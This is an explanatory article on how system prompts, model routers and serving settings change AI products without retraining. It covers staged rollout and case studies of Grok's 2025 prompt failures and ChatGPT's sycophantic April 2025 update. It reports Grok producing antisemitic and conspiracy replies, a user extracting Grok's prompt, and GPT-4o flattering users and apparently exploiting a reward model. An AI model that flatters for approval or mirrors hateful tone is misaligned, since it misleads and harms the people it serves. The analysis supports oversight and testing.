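# System prompts and model routing as live configuration in AI products

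## What can be changed in an AI product without retraining the model

An AI product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training fixes. A company that wants its product to behave differently can train new weights, or it can keep the weights and change the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, the rule that picks which model answers, a default setting, or the software that uses the weights to generate text. These are all live configuration, meaning settings outside the weights that change a running product as soon as someone pushes them to the servers.

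Companies make such changes all the time, often for routine reasons. For example, a model whose training data ends in May has no information about which products its maker sells in November unless someone supplies it. But a change can be made and reach a very large number of people within minutes. In 2025 and 2026, several changes at xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok), OpenAI and Anthropic went badly enough that the companies had to explain them publicly.

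### The path of one request

When a parent asks the Claude app how much children's paracetamol to give their son, the app sends the question to Anthropic's servers, and the product adds a system prompt before it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator can edit at any time. The model receives the instructions and the question as one continuous text. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the instructions supply current information, such as the names of Anthropic's products, and encourage certain behaviours.

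Anthropic's Indonesian-language page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces three versions of the model's system prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The July text has no passage on children's medicines. Under the October text, Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if the parent gives neither, then look up the product's label instead of giving a dose from memory. The November text adds a paragraph on people who want help deciding how to vote. A parent who asked about a dose in September and again in November therefore got a model with the same name working under different instructions.

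Replacing this text requires no training and can take minutes. The new version reaches people who use the web, desktop and mobile apps. It does not reach developers who use Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, because they write their own system prompts. One edit may not reach every chat in the apps either. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions that it does not publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked a newer Claude model about rules for ending abusive conversations that he could not find in the published prompt. According to the model's answer, the product adds further blocks of text depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions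 is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

A company can also insert text in the middle of a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may insert when some condition holds, for example when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories such as risky and harmless) flags a message. Anthropic adds one of them, meant for long conversations, to the end of the user's message. Rewriting a reminder, or moving the threshold that triggers it, changes the product only for conversations that meet the condition, so an engineer who tests the product with a few short, innocent questions won't see the difference.

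A model router is software that decides which model or server answers a given request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user had passed a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, including how often users switched models by hand, so its choices could shift without anyone editing a rule. In Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025), Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, says such systems are attractive because a company can upgrade one piece without changing the rest.

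Routers can act on risk as well as difficulty. In safety rerouting, a classifier flags a request as sensitive or risky, and the router sends it to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. By 24 July, the Opus 5 prompt named Opus 5 as the substitute. Anthropic said that rerouting happens in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the classifier would flag some harmless requests. Changing the substitute model or the classifier's threshold affects only users whose requests the classifier flags, and it doesn't change either model's weights.

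The provider then assigns the request to a machine. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) says that each platform requires its own optimisations, although the company aims for the same quality on all of them. A change to the way requests are distributed across servers therefore affects users who have nothing in common except the servers that handled their requests.

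The product sends settings along with the text. Reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, probably affects quality the most. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an April 2026 post about its programming tool, explains that longer thinking generally gives better output but makes the user wait longer and uses more of their allowance. The product team chooses a default level, which the product sends with each request. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the guide to the rival tool Codex, describes levels from low to extra high and a configuration file where users can set their own default model and effort. A new company-wide default applies to everyone who has never changed the setting, but presumably not to developers whose configuration file already specifies a level.

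The model then uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Sampling code draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Claude's code uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from that list. Suppose the answer to the parent so far ends with "the dose depends on your son's", and the candidates are "weight" at 0.60, "age" at 0.30, "size" at 0.095 and "mood" at 0.005. With *p* = 0.99, the code keeps the first three, which add up to 0.995, and discards "mood". The chance of drawing each remaining token is its original probability divided by 0.995.

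Engineers can change the sampling threshold, the precision of the arithmetic, or the method of ranking tokens. An approximate ranking runs faster than an exact one, at some risk of error among the least likely tokens. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for a particular chip, may also rearrange the arithmetic. Servers, compilers and sampling code together make up the serving stack. Changing the stack usually means deploying new code, which is slower than editing text. A fault can also affect developers who use the API, because the API depends on the same stack, while an edit to the app's system prompt would not affect them.

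### What a retrained model goes through

Changing the model's weights is a longer process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Its main model at the time, GPT-4o, had received five major updates in about a year. Engineers start with a base model and train it on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals rate the responses, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to this process separately before combining them into one candidate model.

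OpenAI then runs offline evaluations of the candidate, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts without real users, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Internal experts also spend time talking to it. Safety evaluations can block the launch, and for the most capable models, people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned groups of real users, and looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

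That process can fail, and OpenAI published its account of it because an update had passed that should not have. But it requires someone to review results and give approval at several points. A company can put a prompt edit through the same checks, but the technology does not require it. The public record reflects this difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the evaluations before release, is dated 24 July and predates any tests the company ran on the October and November prompts. For Claude Code, at least, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

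Updating a system prompt can address a problem sooner than retraining the model. In its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports shortcomings in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with them by updating the Claude app's system prompt, while it works on a training fix for future models. Updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the API, however. A prompt change is also quicker to reverse, because it only requires restoring the old text, whereas OpenAI once needed around 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier set of weights without destabilising the service.

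### Why one line of text is hard to predict

The effect of changing an instruction like "be concise" is harder to predict than the effect of changing a line of conventional code. A compiler rejects many coding mistakes before the program runs, and unit tests, which automatically check that a piece of code returns the expected value for a given input, catch more. Neither helps much with a prompt. Any sentence is accepted as an instruction, and a unit test has no single correct value to compare against, because sampling can give different answers to the same question and whether an answer is brief or curt is a matter of judgement. Testers can run the old and new prompts on a few hundred questions, score the answers and compare the averages, but this only detects changes that those questions cover.

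Instructions also interact. The Opus 5 prompt calls for responses that are "focused, brief, and concise", and for persuasive writing on a disputed question to end with the opposing perspectives. These instructions conflict when a user wants a very short opinion piece. An engineer can't look up which one takes precedence, as they could in ordinary software, because the outcome depends on the model's weights. It may vary with phrasing and from one model to the next. Anthropic has therefore added guidance to keep model-specific prompt changes from affecting other models.

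The standard way to find out what a line of a prompt does is ablation, which means removing one element and measuring the effect. If *S(P)* is the average score with the whole prompt and *S(P − i)* is the score without line *i*, then the line contributes *S(P) − S(P − i)*. The best published example comes from Claude Code. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm from a line that capped the length of the tool's messages, but later ablations on a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one of them.

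Ablation can also mislead when two lines of a prompt ask for nearly the same thing. Removing either one alone changes little because the other remains, so both seem unnecessary. To catch this, a tester has to remove lines in pairs, and a prompt with 100 instructions has 4,950 pairs. Few teams will test them all, and larger groups of lines can interact as well.

A system prompt can also have effects that developers are unlikely to test for. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw the video-game character Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got the example's reply almost word for word, which is unsurprising because he had copied the question from the prompt. He also wondered whether the example might make the model slightly more likely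 to mention axolotls in general, which no obvious evaluation would detect.

It is harder to estimate how often small edits have large effects, because companies write post-mortems on the edits that went wrong but not on the many that changed little. The published cases do show that a harmless-looking line can cause damage even after weeks of testing.

### Staged rollout

Software teams faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing changes to large online services, reports that most incidents at the company start with a push of new code or configuration. It recommends a staged rollout, in which the team releases a change to a growing share of users and checks the results between steps. Meta (2026) describes the same method for its own configuration changes.

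Before any user sees the change, a colleague reviews it and the team runs its offline evaluations. Then a small share of traffic, the canary, receives the new version while the rest, the control, stays on the old one. The team watches the canary for a fixed time, the soak period, before widening the release. If the canary looks worse than the control, the team rolls the product back to its previous version or setting. Google calls this comparison effectively an A/B test, but teams usually use a canary to check for damage, while companies often run A/B tests to find out which version people like better.

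Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests an hour, evenly through the day, and its makers edit the system prompt on this invented but ordinary schedule:

| Stage | Share of requests | Duration | Requests with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1% | 4 hours | 40,000 |
| First widening | 5% | 24 hours | 1,200,000 |
| Second widening | 25% | 24 hours | 6,000,000 |
| Full release | 100% | from hour 52 | all |

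The edit spoils 2% of answers, and someone notices 20 hours after the rollout starts. By then 840,000 requests have used the new prompt, 40,000 in the canary and 800,000 during 16 hours at 5%. About 16,800 of the answers are bad. Releasing the edit to everyone at once would have produced 400,000 bad answers. Both this calculation and Google's own simple model assume that people notice equally fast either way, which makes the staged rollout look better than it is. Fewer users complain when fewer have the problem, and a canary may need many requests before a 2% fault stands out from ordinary variation.

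Much of Google's advice concerns how to interpret a canary's results. A canary that receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests produces an overall error rate of just 1%, which is easy to mistake for background noise, so the team has to track canary and control separately. Comparing the whole service before and after a change is risky because a Monday differs from a Sunday even without a release. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signal. If a chatbot user's first message goes to the canary and the second to the control, the old version has to continue a conversation that already contains the new version's answer. That is a reason to assign whole conversations, or whole users, to one version.

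For an ordinary web service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times, since these track what users experience. These metrics work less well for a chatbot, which can become evasive, flattering, or slightly worse at programming while still responding on time with a success code. A canary release will therefore look healthy unless someone measures the quality of the answers. This may be why Anthropic also promised a broader set of evaluations when it promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its programming tool less capable.

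### Six questions for every case

The incidents at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic involved different products and different kinds of fault. Six questions make them comparable.

1. Who could make the change, and who reviewed it? A training run needs many people and a lot of hardware. A text edit may need one person with the right permissions.
2. What tests did it pass? A change that nobody tested points to a different failure from one that passed every test the company had.
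3. What share of traffic got it first, and for how long? "Gradual" can mean a week at 1% or a single day from nobody to everyone.
4. Who noticed the fault, and when? It could be an automatic alarm, an employee or a user posting screenshots, and the delay counts from the moment the change went live.
5. How did the company undo it, and how fast? Restoring the old version differs from adding a new instruction on top of the faulty one, which is itself another untested edit.
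6. What did the company tell users? Some changes come with an announcement. Others become public only after users have worked out for themselves that something is different.

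## Grok, February to July 2025: three changes to the instructions of a public chatbot

People can use xAI's chatbot Grok privately on its website, in its app or in a tab of the social network X. They can also type "@grok" in a public post on X, and a bot account replies underneath. The bot's input includes the thread. Its replies are public and stay online, where other users and later versions of Grok can find them.

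xAI's instructions to Grok went wrong in three different ways in 2025. In February an employee edited the system prompt without asking anyone, in May somebody got round the company's review, and in July a software update switched on old instructions by accident.

### February: an order to ignore sources

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. Some named Elon Musk, who owns xAI, as a spreader of misinformation, and one held that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Then a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

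Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had come from OpenAI and, Babuschkin wrote, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said Musk was not involved. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review (VentureBeat, *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*).

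Babuschkin's posts leave it unclear whether anyone else saw the change beforehand. He described an employee who consulted nobody, but according to eWeek he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which implies that somebody had a chance to see it. Both could be true if a reviewer approved the edit without thinking about what it would do. His reported posts don't indicate that anyone tested it.

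Babuschkin wrote that xAI reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed out the problem, and according to Futurism's *Get Grokked*, the instructions that Grok printed afterwards no longer contained the order. Babuschkin saw the episode as a sign that "the system is working as it should", because xAI kept its prompts open. In February this seems to have meant mainly that Grok would print its instructions on request. This openness exposed the fault only because a user asked the right question and the instruction was crude enough to recognise at a glance.

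xAI dealt with the death-penalty answer through the prompt too. It added a line telling Grok to reply that, as an AI, it was not allowed to choose who deserves to die. Such a line covers only one question. Whatever in the model's weights produced the original answer stays where it was.

Removing the February instruction did not bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's replies about Musk and Trump stayed softer afterwards, and that in tests in April the model no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. Different search results or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the change, and the cause can't be determined from a published prompt. Babuschkin replied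 "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls as well.

### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt of the @grok bot. The bot began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply on alleged racial killings. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes another who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. When people complained, the bot apologised for going off topic and then returned to South Africa. A standing instruction would explain this well, since the system prompt is sent with every new request and an apology earlier in the thread doesn't remove it.

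Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, first documented the pattern on the same day. Within a few hours the replies stopped and somebody deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement late on Thursday. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints it in full. xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes.

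xAI did not explain how. Normally, code review means that a second person has to approve an edit before it enters the main copy of the code. This offers little protection if the running product reads its prompt from somewhere that an employee can edit directly. The statement names nobody, omits the wording of the edit, and gives the time of the change to within minutes but no time for the repair.

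Grok itself may have revealed some of the wording. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a report in an AI newsletter, quotes part of an instruction that was to apply to Grok's responses "even if the query is unrelated". xAI never confirmed this wording, but if the quotation is accurate, the bot was following its instructions. Anyone who had tried the edited prompt on a dozen ordinary posts would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

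On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. The cause of these replies is harder to trace. The newsletter reports that xAI attributed them to the same unauthorised change, while The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified the connection. The edit reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives", which could have affected its answers about the Holocaust as well as South Africa. But *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported at the time that the prompt xAI published after the repair also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", so the approved instructions are a second possible cause. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

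xAI made three promises in its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team would monitor the bot around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### July, hour by hour

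On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". On Sunday, xAI added several lines to the bot's published prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). They included instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, dated the change to Monday in an interview for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

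At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated what it later called an upstream code path, which is software that handles a request before the bot does. The update reactivated deprecated code, meaning obsolete code that was still present. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's thread about what followed, and the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces it at length. The code appended eleven old instructions to the text that the model received. Most look harmless, such as those to mention news related to a post, leave out links, say when the bot was guessing, and answer in the language of the post. Others called the bot "maximally based", slang for unapologetically frank, and set its tone.

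On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, xAI's staff saw bad replies and began to investigate. In one widely read thread, the bot claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as the owner of an account with the surname Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and wrote "every damn time" about the surname. When asked to explain, it posted stereotypes about Jews. A user then asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the "problem", and it named Adolf Hitler. In other threads, the bot called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote violent rape narratives at users' request.

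At 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled the bot on X, giving "increased abusive usage" as the reason. NPR's reporting suggests that the shutdown came in steps, since text replies stopped first and the bot kept posting images for a while. In a statement that evening, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech "since being made aware of the content". This wording suggests that people outside the company reported the replies, although in the later account xAI's own staff observed them. If staff noticed before noon, more than three hours passed before they switched the bot off.

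Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission over the posts, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. On 12 July, xAI published its technical account with an apology. The company said it had deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, and tested the fix by simulating the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

### The three lines

xAI ran ablations on the bot's instructions and found that three of the eleven were responsible, according to a passage of the account preserved in Willison (2025).

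One instruction opens with "You tell it like it is" and adds "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A language model continues text in ways that resemble its training data, and people who say they don't mind causing offence often go on to cause it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. The instruction didn't ask for hatred of anyone, but it made offensive continuations more probable and removed a reason to avoid them.

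xAI's explanation puts particular weight on another line: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." In a thread about football, this produces a friendly reply about football. In a thread that neo-Nazis have started, the tone to reflect is theirs. According to xAI, the line made the bot put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. It also creates a feedback loop. Each reply becomes part of the thread, so a user can push the bot slightly further, and the next reply has a more extreme tone to match.

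The remaining line was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by a ban on repeating information already in the post. A refusal would not have followed the instruction to be human and engaging, and xAI found that the bot would give unethical or controversial opinions to hold the user's interest. The ban on repetition may have made the replies worse, an effect xAI doesn't discuss, because a bot that must match the tone of a hateful post without repeating its content has to write something new in that tone.

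xAI published no scores from these ablations and no list of the posts it used, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the lines would have been enough alone. Nor did it explain what else was in the prompt during the tests. The "politically incorrect" line that xAI had added over the weekend was live for most of the 16 hours, if not all of them, and leaving it in or taking it out could have changed the result.

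### Why the tests missed it

xAI says it tests a new version of the model in two rounds. Before connecting the model to the bot, it evaluates the model alone for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then tests the model and bot together, with the bot's system prompt and tools, against the range of personas that appear on X. This second round includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Once a version is live, technical staff monitor it, and xAI also relies on user feedback.

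A new model triggers both rounds of tests. xAI says the 7 July update did not involve the model, so the update would not have triggered the tests under the procedure xAI describes in detail. However, xAI's account opens with a broader claim that the company evaluates changes to @grok before releasing them. If this covers upstream code, either somebody skipped the tests or the tests missed the fault. xAI leaves the question open, and it mentions no canary or other partial release.

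Tests can also miss a fault like this because they use the wrong text. Suppose testers try the approved prompt from its file on a thousand sample posts. If other code adds text to that prompt in the live product, they have tested a prompt that no user will get. A simple safeguard is to record the complete text that reaches the model in production and compare it with the approved version. Eleven extra instructions would show up immediately, before anyone had to judge whether a reply was witty or hateful. xAI said in July that it had added "observability systems" and pre-release processes, but did not describe them.

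xAI's May promises did not help much. The rule against unreviewed prompt edits had no effect because nobody edited the prompt, and publishing the prompt did not help because the instructions came from elsewhere in the code. Willison found that the line "You tell it like it is" had never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's explanation, but it also means nobody outside the company could have found the line by reading the repository.

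Round-the-clock monitoring should have been the measure best suited to this fault, since it works no matter how a change is made. The update went live at 11 PM, but by xAI's account its staff saw the bad replies the next morning. Perhaps few people provoked the bot overnight. An hourly count of bad replies would have shown whether the monitoring team missed them or there were few to see, but xAI did not give one.

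### Does the explanation fit?

xAI's account covers 16 hours, and some of the trouble started earlier. The Daily Dot reported that users were digging up strange Grok replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, whom Axios quotes, pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. Neither observation proves that the worst posts would have appeared without the update. "Every damn time" is also an ordinary expression of annoyance, and a reply can be strange without being antisemitic. But something had evidently changed in the bot before Monday night.

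The Steinberg thread is also hard for xAI to explain as Grok mirroring the person who asked, because in NPR's description Grok brought up the surname itself. Critics took such replies as evidence that the antisemitism came from the bot. Screenshots can't quite establish this, because they don't show everything the model received. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, warns that a message to Grok can contain instructions invisible to other readers. xAI's explanation also covers more than mirroring the person who asks, since it said the old code had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts". CBS News reported users' observation that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. If so, the material came from X but not necessarily from the person asking. The reply that named Hitler is easier for xAI to explain, because the question directly prompted that answer.

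The "politically incorrect" line is the obvious rival explanation, and at the time many people thought it was the cause. It was public, it was new, and xAI removed it within days. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected excerpts from the repository's commits, which are its individually recorded changes. (They also write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" in July. xAI used that word in May, and in July it described an unintended effect of its own update.)

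| Date of commit | Commit | Change to the published prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | c5de4a1 | Removes the line about not shying away from "politically incorrect" claims |
| 12 July | 82a9ce7 | Adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 July | e6157db8 | Removes a passage that allowed dry humour and vulgarity and told the bot never to "parrot the crap from context" |
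| 15 July | e6157db8 | Adds an instruction to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI |

NPR dates the removal to Tuesday 8 July, which may reflect a difference in time zones. Removing the line on the day of the outburst shows that xAI thought it might be dangerous, or at least that it looked bad. It doesn't show that the line caused anything, because xAI shut down the bot and deleted the other instructions at around the same time. The commit of 12 July is more informative, because xAI used it to restore a very similar permission only four days after the outburst. A company would be unlikely to do that if its own tests had just implicated the original, so the commit suggests that xAI believed its explanation. It doesn't show whether the tests were good enough to justify that belief.

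Other instructions also changed over the weekend. In thezvi's post, a user called Wyatt Walls points to a much larger edit two days before that line changed, which removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X and search results. Removing them might well make a bot more susceptible to extremist posts, the symptom xAI attributed to the deprecated code. Another user in the same post noticed biased answers at a time when the published prompts had not changed. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, so the live prompt may have changed before the public one did. With this many changes in four days, the timing of the bad replies is not enough to identify a single cause.

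Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), which describes the model more than its instructions. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that he also discussed what future models should train on. xAI, by contrast, said the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

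The two statements are compatible if "independent" means only that the update did not change the model's weights. The same eleven instructions could produce mild rudeness from one model and praise of Hitler from another. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. He didn't test this, but if he was right, Grok's weights were part of the cause, whichever instruction triggered the behavior.

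Some observers thought xAI had changed the weights too. Before the July changes, Musk had asked his followers for "divisive facts" to use in Grok's training, according to a column in HeraldNet, and thezvi's default explanation was that the model had been trained further. In *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested that the bot was already running an early version of the next model, Grok 4, and that a real fix would probably require retraining.

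The best evidence against this is that reports at the time described problems only with the public bot. Private Grok chats seemed normal, and xAI said that no other service had been affected. If both products used the same weights, the cause must have been something other than the weights, such as the bot's instructions, its search results or the threads it received. But xAI did not publish which version of the model the bot was running that week, and if it differed from the one in the private chats, the comparison is much weaker evidence.

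An experiment could separate the possibilities by running the same X threads through the model from before that week's changes and the model from after, each with and without the eleven instructions. Bad replies from both models, but only with the instructions, would support xAI's explanation. Bad replies from only the newer model would point to its training, and if they also required the instructions, both causes would be at work. If the two models were identical, that would rule out retraining. xAI's ablations varied the instructions but, as far as its account shows, not the model.

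The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a separate test, in which the *New York Times* compared versions of Grok from May to July. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and simple edits to the prompt accounted for most of the movement. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Evidently, prompts can change a model's politics a lot, but the weights limit the effect more on some subjects than on others. The test did not measure antisemitism, so it can't show which change caused the outburst.

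The old instructions probably made the replies of 8 July much worse, but xAI had already changed the bot's prompt that week, and possibly its model too.

### Grok 4 and the posts that stayed online

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, a day after it switched off the bot, and two new faults soon appeared. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the events of the previous days, and answered "MechaHitler". Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, and it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

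The surname fault resulted directly from the earlier failure. xAI had deleted the old instructions and many of the posts, but it couldn't delete the news reports and jokes about them. A model with a search tool could still find those, so restoring the earlier prompt did not undo all the effects of the failure.

The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) observed that no published instruction told Grok 4 to consult Musk's views. xAI still addressed the habit through the prompt. In a version that The Decoder reported on 13 July, xAI wrote that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The commit of 15 July then added the line about independent analysis. In a separate commit, xAI told the model not to trust third-party sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added "even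 when asked".

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that also tells the model to reject any inappropriate or vulgar posts in search results that Grok had produced earlier. xAI was now using the system prompt to protect the model from posts it had written under previous instructions.

The public record of these edits became thinner afterwards. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and the bot on X. But a copy of xAI's GitHub page from late October or later lists the repository's last update as 2 September. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which implies that he no longer counted xAI.

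xAI also unintentionally leaked some of Grok's instructions, which was a different problem from a faulty edit. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that the Grok website was exposing the prompts for characters such as a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist was instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

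In August 2026 some users again received bizarre replies. Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026) dates the main episode to 24 August and the earliest signs, in a version called Grok Lite, to 19 August, but it is a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, attributed the replies to a "rare temporary generation glitch", without specifying whether the prompt, the model or the serving stack was the cause.

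## ChatGPT, April 2025: a flattering model, a prompt patch and a rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began to flatter users excessively. The fault was in the model's weights, which OpenAI had changed by retraining. OpenAI then changed the system prompt as an emergency remedy while it restored an older version of the model.

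Some early accounts wrongly blamed the system prompt for the flattery, and OpenAI was partly responsible for the error. Aidan McLaughlin, who works there, wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) therefore presented an instruction in the prompt as the cause, then added a correction once OpenAI had confirmed that it wasn't. A few days later, Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, described the update as a new set of weights and a change to the prompt.

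### How the flattery got into the weights

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Training can accidentally teach this behaviour because OpenAI's reward signals include whether users like an answer, as well as whether it is correct and safe. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier chats) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

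An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem. The primary signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 4 points higher. Engineers first test each new signal separately, giving it 30% of the total weight and the primary signal 70%. In both tests, the honest reply wins by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9 points. When they add both new signals at 30% each, the primary signal keeps 40% of the weight, and the honest reply's margin becomes 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2 points. Training now favours flattery, even though neither separate test showed a problem.

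OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the teams that analyzed the update found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

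Thumbs-up data is especially risky to train on. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. In ChatGPT, the person rating an answer is always the one who wrote the prompt, and people who have just shared a business plan are poor judges of whether praise for it is deserved. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs-up clicks, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. This guess is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

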